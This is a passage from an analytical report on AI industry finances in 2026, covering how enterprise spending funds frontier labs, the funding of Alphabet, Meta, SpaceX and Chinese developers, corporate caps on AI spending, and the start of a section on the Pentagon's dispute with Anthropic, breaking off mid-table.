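
Even $6 probably overstates the customer's influence. Amazon was already spending more than its operations brought in and was raising outside money to continue, so losing some storage customers would be unlikely to make it invest less in a lab.

Far more of the profit goes into data centres, and the labs pay rent for the part they use. Ordinary customers help Amazon pay for construction, but the rent is meant to return that money with a profit. The labs also use only some of the capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had 15% to 20%. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and businesses that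 use Gemini. Of the three providers, only Google also uses its profits to pay directly for training a leading family of models.

A company that rents AI chips to run its own software may even make training more expensive, because it competes with the labs for scarce capacity. Epoch AI noted in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026.

Buyers can tell model spending from other cloud spending when they choose the model themselves. On Bedrock they can pick Claude or an OpenAI model, or run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3, which earns neither lab any revenue. Separating the spending is harder when a software supplier includes a lab's model in the price of its product, because the buyer may not know which model it is using or how the supplier pays for it.

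A customer's choice of seller can affect a lab's revenue as much as its choice of model. OpenAI loses the full price when a business stops buying its models directly, but no revenue when the business stops buying them from Microsoft. A business that cancelled its whole Amazon contract to put pressure on Anthropic would have to move its storage, databases and applications elsewhere, though most of these bring Anthropic almost nothing. It could remove nearly all of its contribution to Anthropic by keeping the contract and switching to another lab's models.

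## Developers funded by other means: Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese labs

Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and SpaceX own other large businesses, and several Chinese developers rely mainly on investors' money. If these companies can train frontier models without many business customers, enterprise revenue is not necessary to stay in the race, and buyers who withhold their spending have less influence than Anthropic's accounts suggest.

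### Alphabet: advertising profits and a quarter of the world's AI chips

Advertising pays for most of what Alphabet does. According to its annual report for 2024, the division that includes Google Search and YouTube made an operating profit of about $121 billion that year, and Google Cloud made about $6 billion. Google Cloud has grown since. The Search and YouTube division's 2024 profit was more than twice what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

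Epoch AI estimated that Google owned the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and that about four million of them were running. About half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, shares the rest with other uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch guessed that DeepMind accounts for slightly under half of the running chips, including those that run Gemini for cloud customers. That is just under two million, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI, but the estimates are too rough to show which lab had more.

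If businesses stopped buying models, DeepMind could run experiments on some of the chips that now serve Gemini to Google's cloud customers. Google could not immediately reassign the capacity it has promised to Anthropic. Anthropic must pay for that capacity even if it does not use it, so Google would keep collecting rent for as long as Anthropic could pay.

Alphabet has nevertheless begun to need outside money, because its capital expenditure was running at more than $200 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) puts the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at $191 billion in 2025 and only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. The companies have borrowed to fill the gap.

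A collapse in enterprise sales would make Alphabet's borrowing harder to justify, because the company is building partly for cloud customers. But it could cut the construction meant for those customers and still have enough advertising profit to train Gemini.

### Meta: frontier research on advertising money

Meta depends on advertising even more than Alphabet does. Ads brought in about 98% of its revenue in 2024, when its operating profit was about $69 billion. It earns so little from selling models to businesses that a collapse in enterprise AI revenue would have little direct effect on it.

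Meta's chips also help earn the money that pays for its research. At the end of 2025, it owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, roughly 10% of the world's AI compute. Outside estimates from mid-2025 put about half of Meta's chips in frontier AI and half in the recommender systems that choose which posts and ads people see. These systems are also large neural networks, and better ones keep users on Instagram longer. Meta could therefore justify buying many of its chips even without a frontier lab.

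Later in 2025, Meta made frontier AI a priority. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta also signed large contracts to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and the chip-rental company CoreWeave, so some of its advertising income now goes to Google, a direct rival. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Meta's frontier lab probably had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

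Investors have so far tolerated this spending, and those who lent for the Hyperion data centre treated the debt much like Meta's own. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote him, but they can sell their shares. In 2022, advertising revenue weakened while Meta was spending heavily on virtual reality. The shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value, and Meta then laid off 11,000 people. A fall in advertising revenue would therefore threaten Meta's research budget more than a fall in businesses' spending on AI models.

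### SpaceX: a competitor that lives partly on Anthropic's rent

SpaceX has absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX appears to have a profitable business outside AI, launching rockets and selling satellite internet through Starlink, but its AI division earns a large part of its revenue by renting chips to Anthropic.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports the terms from SpaceX's registration statement. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for May and June 2026, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If the lease runs its full term, SpaceX will receive more than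 $40 billion. Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, said the company would use Colossus for inference.

At the end of 2025, xAI was using the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s, and Colossus 1 made up nearly half of that. SpaceX can spare Colossus 1 partly because it plans to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s.

Anthropic probably pays a high price for its Colossus lease, and Epoch AI also suspected a large premium. If the rent covered only Colossus 1, it would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, above the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch assumes when estimating training costs. The actual hourly price is lower because the lease also includes an undisclosed part of Colossus 2.

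SpaceX may recover the cost of Colossus 1 from about ten months of rent. Epoch AI estimates that a complete AI data centre costs about $38 million per megawatt. If Colossus 1 has the same ratio of chips to power as OpenAI's data centres, its capacity is about 335 megawatts and it would cost about $13 billion at that price. The payback would take longer once Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is included, but it would still be fast for a data centre. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* concludes that the rent could repay the investment in under a month, based on a draft in which SpaceX put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. That cost can hardly include the chips, given Epoch's estimate.

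SpaceX's third-quarter results show how much the rent matters. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, gives the following figures.

| SpaceX, July–September 2026 | Revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|
| AI, including leased compute, Grok and the social network X | 7.56 |
| Connectivity, mostly Starlink | 5.25 |
| Space | 1.77 |
| Total | about 14.6 |

At the full rate, Anthropic's rent would be $3.75 billion a quarter, or half of the AI division's revenue and a quarter of SpaceX's total. SpaceX's operating profit was $2.79 billion, of which Starlink and related services earned $2.37 billion. Without that rent, and with the same costs, SpaceX would have had an operating loss of about $1 billion. Its purchase of the coding tool Cursor also added to AI revenue, and it leases compute to Google, another direct competitor.

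The rent equals about 22% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so roughly $22 of every $100 a business pays for Claude goes to the developer of Grok. A company that chose Claude to avoid supporting Musk's lab would still support it indirectly. The share could grow, because Anthropic's later agreements with SpaceX raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

Rent still covers only part of SpaceX's planned spending. The company invested $19.6 billion in capital projects in the third quarter, about five times Anthropic's rent. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that capital expenditure will be about $70 billion in 2026 and $197.4 billion in the 2028 financial year, and that debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Some of this money will go to satellites and rockets, but SpaceX will need lenders who believe that somebody will rent or use its chips.

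### The Chinese labs: many users and little revenue

Chinese developers come closest to racing without enterprise revenue. An October 2026 Epoch AI study by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho found that six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do (summarised by Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The table compares each company's annualized revenue around September with the two American labs' combined $105 billion.

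| Chinese developer | Annualized AI revenue, $ billion | Share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.3% |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| Moonshot | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8% |

The figures for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, mainly cover sales of access to their models, so they leave out much of what the two companies earn from AI.

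The study describes five ways Chinese companies make money from AI. 张 gives the details in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a report on the news site Wallstreetcn.

Consumer apps have large audiences but bring in little money. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. In the first nine months of 2025, only 6% of MiniMax's app users paid, and the gross margin on its apps was 4.7%, compared with 69.4% on its sales to developers and businesses.

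The Chinese labs also sell access to their models by the token, but most of them publish the models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can sell the same model. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026. A day later, 12 other companies were offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them at lower prices. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens there fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. The volume it served fell by 70%, while total use of the model grew by 17%. DeepSeek is thought to receive only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. This limits how much money for training the Chinese labs gain when businesses switch to open-weight models.

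Custom systems for businesses and governments earn higher margins, about 49% at Z.ai in 2025, but each one needs staff to deliver and maintain it. Z.ai reduced custom systems from 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

The fourth source is licence fees. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that requires companies selling access to the model to sign a commercial agreement if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. It has sought up to 30% of what the large American cloud providers earn from K3. The licence may be hard to enforce, because American copyright law generally requires a human author and it is unclear whether the law protects model weights.

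Finally, large Chinese companies profit from AI indirectly, as Alphabet and Meta do. Alibaba sells more cloud services because of AI, and ByteDance sells advertisements to producers of AI-generated short dramas. About 128,000 short dramas came out in China in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95% of them made with AI, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. Wallstreetcn reported in September that ByteDance's revenue reached $120 billion in the first half of 2026 and that AI spending had cut its profit to $20 billion. ByteDance's target of $4 billion from model access in 2026 would be less than 2% of its revenue.

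The smaller companies have no such business to support them, and their research budgets have been small by American standards. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public that they had spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute over twelve months ending in 2025, which together came to about 7% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. They could compete on these budgets partly because they learned from the leading labs, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

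Z.ai's revenue has since grown enough to help fund its research. At the 24.6% margin it earned on model access in the first half of 2026, sales of $1.8 billion a year would leave about $440 million, twice its earlier R&D compute bill. But its research budget is probably much larger now. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Z.ai was recruiting mainly for business sales, while MiniMax and Moonshot were hiring mainly for marketing.

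Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, describes overseas demand as the Chinese labs' main source of growth, because Chinese customers pay little for text models.

### Money or chips

Investors are willing to fund Chinese labs that have very little revenue. In October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, twelve times its annualized revenue, with backing from the internet company Tencent (Peng, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, 2026). China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) cited estimates that valued Moonshot at 50 times revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. The DeepSeek multiple assumes revenue of only $0.5 billion, and it would halve using Epoch's revenue figure, which is twice as high. Z.ai had revenue of $106 million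 in 2025, and its market value at times passed HK$1 trillion (about $130 billion), according to Fortune (2026).

Rhodium Group argues that China's AI companies are short of both money and chips. It expects AI infrastructure spending in China to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), still only 15% to 20% of the American level. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies rely on share sales and bank loans instead of bonds, so a fall in the stock market would affect them sooner. Rhodium expects state investment to go mainly to chipmaking, not to frontier labs.

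Tencent's capital expenditure declined during 2025 because it had difficulty getting AI chips, although it could afford them. Alibaba, which can make its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, had less trouble.

American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies had been able to legally rent the chips remotely in other countries. The success of Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. By August 2026 the US government was mapping how Chinese labs rented Nvidia chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had restricted such rentals itself. It required its partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, and the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips rose to $2.8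 million.

The government's own rule took effect on 19 November. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant amounts of compute to Chinese companies. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers any customer whose ultimate parent is Chinese, including foreign subsidiaries. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, so ByteDance could keep renting chips abroad for the systems it uses to sell advertising, but not for training its best models.

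The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports the first effects of the new rule, citing unnamed sources. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, in November, but may now delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. One source blamed the delay partly on American labs' better defences against distillation. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

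Chinese labs have other sources of chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, nearly as much capacity as OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. Trade records also suggest that chips are reaching China through Malaysia. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Domestic chips are also improving, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model entirely on them. But after the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put loans for related data centres on hold.

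Chip supply probably limits the best-funded labs more than money does at the end of 2026. Money still matters, because $12 billion would pay for only about a third of a gigawatt at Epoch's price for a complete data centre, before any black-market premium. But if Moonshot can't rent more chips, extra revenue from Western businesses that adopt Kimi K3 will do little to speed up its next model, though it could pay for staff or for chips at higher prices.

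### What would survive a collapse in business sales

The estimates below are rough. They assume that businesses everywhere stop buying AI models for a year, that advertising, Starlink and other sales hold steady, and that investors and lenders do not panic.

| Developer | Main source of frontier money | What it would lose | Frontier budget left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Advertising profit | Gemini sales to businesses, and rent if labs defaulted | Nearly all |
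| Meta | Advertising profit | Very little directly | Nearly all |
| SpaceX | Share sales, loans and rent | Anthropic's rent, Cursor and part of Grok's sales | 60% to 80% |
| ByteDance, Alibaba | Advertising, e-commerce and cloud | Model-access sales and some cloud growth | Most |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | Investors | Most of their revenue, except from consumer apps | Most, until the cash ran out |

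The range for SpaceX compares its lost revenue with its total capital expenditure in the third quarter. The 80% figure assumes that it lost only the rent Anthropic pays, and the 60% figure assumes that it lost all of its AI revenue. SpaceX would also get the Colossus chips back, so Grok's researchers might have more compute even as the company's finances got worse.

Losing their customers would at first do the Chinese independents little harm, because customers paid for so little of their work. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai's costs were more than eleven times its revenue, so losing every customer would have removed less than a tenth of its funds. Its 2026 revenue is many times larger, so it would lose more now. The labs' investors are also paying for expected future sales, and few would buy shares at 50 times revenue if the customers had just disappeared.

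Alphabet and Meta would be much less exposed if lenders pulled back, since advertising could pay for their training runs. But Alphabet sells more AI to businesses every year and has promised lenders that it will cover part of the rent on data centres built for Anthropic. SpaceX now depends on a rival's business customers for a quarter of its revenue.

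## The 2026 backlash against AI bills

In the first half of 2026, many businesses spent far more on AI than they had planned. From late spring they began to cut back by capping each employee's usage, choosing cheaper models and moving simple work to open-weight ones. Companies acted separately and to save money, but their cuts are the closest thing so far to a large fall in enterprise demand. The cuts came just after a spring in which Anthropic could not meet all its customers' demand, so a cut by one customer did not always reduce Anthropic's sales.

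### From leaderboards to caps

*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a paper on measuring companies' AI costs, cites data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. In February 2026, the median business in that data was already spending four times as much on AI as a year earlier.

Some large employers pushed usage higher still, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon ranked employees by token use, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). A leaderboard at Meta called "Claudeconomics" tracked the 250 heaviest users. Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some had agents do hours of pointless research to climb the ranking, as 龙 reported in *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实* on the news site Wallstreetcn.

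Uber also ranked its teams by usage, and it spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that the overrun was unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before coding agents took off. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the extra usage with more useful features for customers.

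Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported a consultant's claim that a client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month. That would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. This figure is the most dramatic but also the least well supported, because it rests on one unnamed person's account.

Bills rose even though tokens were getting cheaper. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a brief in which the consultancy Bain found that token prices halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while companies' token use grew by 450%. A company that followed this pattern bought 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, so its bill became 2.75 times as large. Agents account for much of the growth in token use because they call a model repeatedly to finish one task.

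Sellers also changed how they charged. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, moved from flat subscriptions to billing by the token, and some users expected their monthly bill to rise from $29 to nearly $750, according to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. Under the flat fee, the seller had covered the extra cost of serving the heaviest users.

By June large companies were limiting AI use. Uber confirmed its cap to Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026), and Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reported the restrictions at AT&T and the end of Amazon's leaderboard. Lucas Nolan's *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (2026) relayed a 404 Media report on the bank Citi, backed by internal emails. The information on caps at Workday, Stripe and the two unnamed companies in the table comes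 from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry. SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 companies, most of which had set hard limits, and 龙 summarised its findings.

| Company | Limit in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool |
| AT&T | Some employees lost full access to GitHub Copilot |
| Citi | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 switched off on 24 June |
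| Workday, Stripe | About $2,000 a month per employee |
| A large drug company | $500 a month per person, or $1,000 on request |
| A large defence manufacturer | $250 a month per person |
| Accenture | $29 a month per person from central funds, the rest from project budgets (October) |

Accenture denied that its $29 was a firm limit, according to Waterschoot's *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (2026). Databricks, a data-software company, set no limit for its engineers, as 张 noted in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*.

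Many of these caps affect few people. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer using Claude Code costs $150 to $250 a month on average, and only one user in ten spends more than $30 a day, or about $600 over twenty working days. Uber's limit of $1,500 would therefore stop only the heaviest users, although they may account for a large part of the bill. Spending is similarly concentrated among companies in Ramp's data, where the top 1% spent about $90,000 per employee a year, the top 10% about $7,300 and the median company $136.

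Companies also paid less for the work they kept. A travel-technology company changed its default Claude model from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, and the defence manufacturer switched off Opus 4.8. Executives at the software companies Palantir and Box said more customers wanted to send simple tasks to cheap or open-weight models. Microsoft was testing open-weight replacements for some of the Claude models in its own products. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said Microsoft aimed to eventually stop paying it.

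Uber says it lowered its cost per token by changing the default model, showing engineers what they were spending and making better use of caching, which gives a discount on text a model has recently processed. Over the same period, it quadrupled the number of employees using frontier tools. Its chief technology officer did not say whether total compute use had risen or fallen, so the lower cost per token may not have reduced what Uber pays the labs.

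### A shortage on the other side

While these companies were overspending, Anthropic was running short of chips. In late March 2026 heavy users of Claude complained that they were hitting their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic had made usage count faster towards the limits at busy times, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reported that frequent outages were driving some business customers to competitors. OpenAI, which had more compute, said it would double its own limits, but was also closing its video generator, Sora, partly to free chips.

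Anthropic could not quickly buy more compute. The head of one cloud company said all the power available through 2026 was already taken, and by May the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also been cautious about ordering too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported his warning that there was "no hedge on earth" against buying compute for customers who never arrived. He preferred to lose some customers in the short term than take that risk.

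A lab with more customers than it can serve could raise its prices until some of them left. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI compute, told Scientific American that labs preferred to limit usage so that everybody could keep using their products. This rationing leaves some demand unmet, so when one customer cancels, others can use the freed compute.

Suppose a lab rents enough chips to serve $100 million of usage a month and must pay the rent whether or not it uses them. Then a customer that spends $20 million a month cancels. The table compares a lab that has been rationing with one that has spare chips.

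| $ million a month | Lab that is rationing | Lab with spare chips |
|---|---|---|
| Usage customers want before the cancellation | 130 | 90 |
| Sales before | 100 | 90 |
| Usage customers want afterwards | 110 | 70 |
| Sales afterwards | 100 | 70 |
| Serving capacity left over | 0 | 30 |

The lab that was rationing capacity gives the freed capacity to customers it had been turning away, so its sales and research budget stay the same. The lab with spare chips loses $20 million a month and still owes the rent. Its researchers can use the idle chips, so research compute may rise at first. But the lab has less money for staff and future compute, so research may suffer when its current contracts run out.

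In the spring, Anthropic only partly resembled the rationing lab. Heim notes that usage limits apply mostly to monthly subscriptions, and subscribers do not pay more when their limits rise. If a business that paid by the token cancelled and existing subscribers used up the freed capacity, Anthropic would lose that revenue despite its queue. It would recover the money only if the capacity went to new subscribers, customers who would otherwise have left, or businesses that paid by the token and had been unable to get enough. Reports of business customers leaving over outages suggest that the queue included some businesses in this last group.

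By the third quarter Anthropic could rent extra chips at a premium when its customers or its own research needed them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). If such a lab loses a customer, it can let its most expensive rentals lapse, so it loses much less money than the customer was paying.

### Moving chips between research and customers

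Some people argue that rationing is a choice, because a lab can move chips from research to customers within weeks or months. Heim cites reports that about 60% of lab compute goes to R&D. If the other 40% serves customers, moving 10% of a lab's chips out of research would raise its serving capacity by a quarter. Customers pay more for tokens than the tokens cost to produce, so a lab that was losing money could become profitable by moving enough chips. If demand fell, it could return them to research.

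Labs shift compute over short periods. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, a source told Axios, which is possible because customers use models mostly while awake. OpenAI also moved chips when it closed Sora, but it took them from a product, not from research.

Anthropic's response to its chip shortage suggests that labs are reluctant to cut research compute by much. In the spring it limited customers' usage and lost some of them. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute while probably spending more than that on R&D compute. It chose to pay for this expensive rental even though it could have avoided much of it by cutting research.

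There is less evidence of chips moving the other way, from serving customers to research. OpenAI's researchers ran many more experiments in October, when its sales had stopped growing, but nobody has shown that they used chips that customers had left idle. Location may also limit such moves. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so chips spread across many serving sites are probably more useful for experiments and for generating data.

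### How buyers respond to price

The labs' revenue also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one.

Three studies estimate it from usage on OpenRouter.

| Study | What it compares | Gain when the price is 10% lower |
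|---|---|---|
| Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* | Sellers of the same model, from day to day | Slightly over 10% more tokens |
| Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Different models, allowing for capability | About 7% more market share |
| *State of AI* (2026) | All models, with no allowance for capability | 0.5% to 0.7% more tokens |

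The lowest figure is the least useful because better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides much of the effect of price. OpenRouter produced the study behind that figure with the venture-capital firm a16z, one of its investors, and both gain if people believe customers will pay for premium models. The highest figure probably overstates the response of the whole market, because a buyer can easily switch between two sellers of the same model. Three of that paper's four authors worked at Microsoft or Amazon, which sell models, though the paper is not a company statement. Zhang and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too low, since expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss.

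If their estimate is right, halving a model's price raises its usage by about 60% and cuts its revenue by about 20%, in a market of constant size. Price cuts would therefore reduce the labs' revenue in the short run. Total spending has risen anyway, probably because better models created new uses, such as coding agents. Rogelberg cites an index in which the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025.

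Capability matters much more than price. Zhang and colleagues find that a capability advantage of one standard deviation across models multiplies a model's share of usage about fifteenfold. The effect is strongest in programming and weakest in trivia. SemiAnalysis estimates that coding brings in more than 70% of the recurring revenue of both OpenAI and Anthropic. That looks too high for OpenAI, which gets about half of its revenue from consumers, but coding is clearly the largest business use, and it is also where customers have the least reason to accept a weaker model.

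Usage on OpenRouter shifted towards cheap models in 2026. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that models costing less than $1 per million input tokens handled 18% of requests in January and 41% in June. Chinese open-weight models rose above half of all tokens early in the year. This reversed a decline in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the open-weight share fell from 45% in August to 25% in December, although such models cost almost 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability.

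Open models can handle a large share of tokens while receiving a much smaller share of spending. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open ones, which would give them 96% of spending. At the same price ratio, closed models with half of the tokens would still collect 86% of spending. That fall in token share would have cut their revenue by more than a third if total tokens had stayed the same, but OpenRouter's weekly volume grew about sixfold in the year to May 2026.

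OpenRouter is also a poor guide to large companies. It handled just under 1% of the market in Nagle and Yue's data, its customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and businesses with negotiated contracts are absent. In firm-level data from Microsoft's cloud up to mid-2025, Demirer and colleagues found that most firms that used several models still gave more than 90% of their usage to one of them. A better measure of how much money has moved to open-weight models is the revenue of companies that specialise in running them. Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten and similar firms had combined annualized revenue of just over $4 billion by the summer, according to SemiAnalysis, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in August. The full amount is larger because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell open-weight models too.

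### What happened to the labs' revenue

Many companies had their caps in place by July, so a general fall in demand should have appeared in the third quarter. Anthropic's growth did slow sharply, to 47%. Without the roughly $600 million it lost to price cuts and discounts, it would have grown about 52%, so lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown.

Monthly growth was weaker than the quarterly total made it look. Henry Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, noticed that Anthropic had reached a run-rate of $65 billion by July, which left little room for growth in August and September. With the revenue Anthropic later reported, his method gives growth of about 4% a month, compared with roughly 35% a month in the second quarter. Blodget suggested that customers might be using cheaper models, but he also said that August is a slow month and that Anthropic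 might have been unable to serve more demand.

The first of these explanations doesn't fit October well. Anthropic's run-rate rose by about 14% that month, although companies were still limiting their employees' AI use and Accenture's memo had only just leaked. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 5.5, and better models seem to have affected its sales more than its customers' budgets did.

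Other labs' results are also evidence against a general cut in spending. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter and its business sales doubled, before a flat October and November. OpenAI and Anthropic together added about $8.7 billion of quarterly revenue in the third quarter, up from $7.8 billion in the second. Their combined growth rate still fell from about 75% to 48%, and it might have been higher without the caps.

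The companies in the headlines were too small a part of the market to change these totals. SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta, which was spending nearly $50,000 per employee a year at list prices, provided only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's customer revenue. If Meta had halved its spending, Anthropic would have lost about two days' growth at the second quarter's pace. Most businesses were still spending very little, so new usage at many of them could outweigh limits at a few heavy users.

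## Buyers who left over policy: the Pentagon and the ChatGPT boycotts

In 2026, some companies capped their AI bills to save money, while two other groups of buyers withdrew because they objected to a lab's policies. The US Defense Department dropped Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on military use. QuitGPT, a consumer campaign, asked people to leave ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had accepted the military's terms.

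### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let these customers use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

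That autumn the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

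Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

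Hegseth's order went far beyond the department's own purchases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the US military, so the order, read literally, would have stopped them from renting chips to Anthropic or selling Claude. The Pentagon, a customer worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, could then have cut off much of the company's compute. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*, Amodei said the law was too narrow to affect business unrelated to Pentagon contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for this part of his order, but he had not withdrawn it by late August.

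### Two courts, two answers

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
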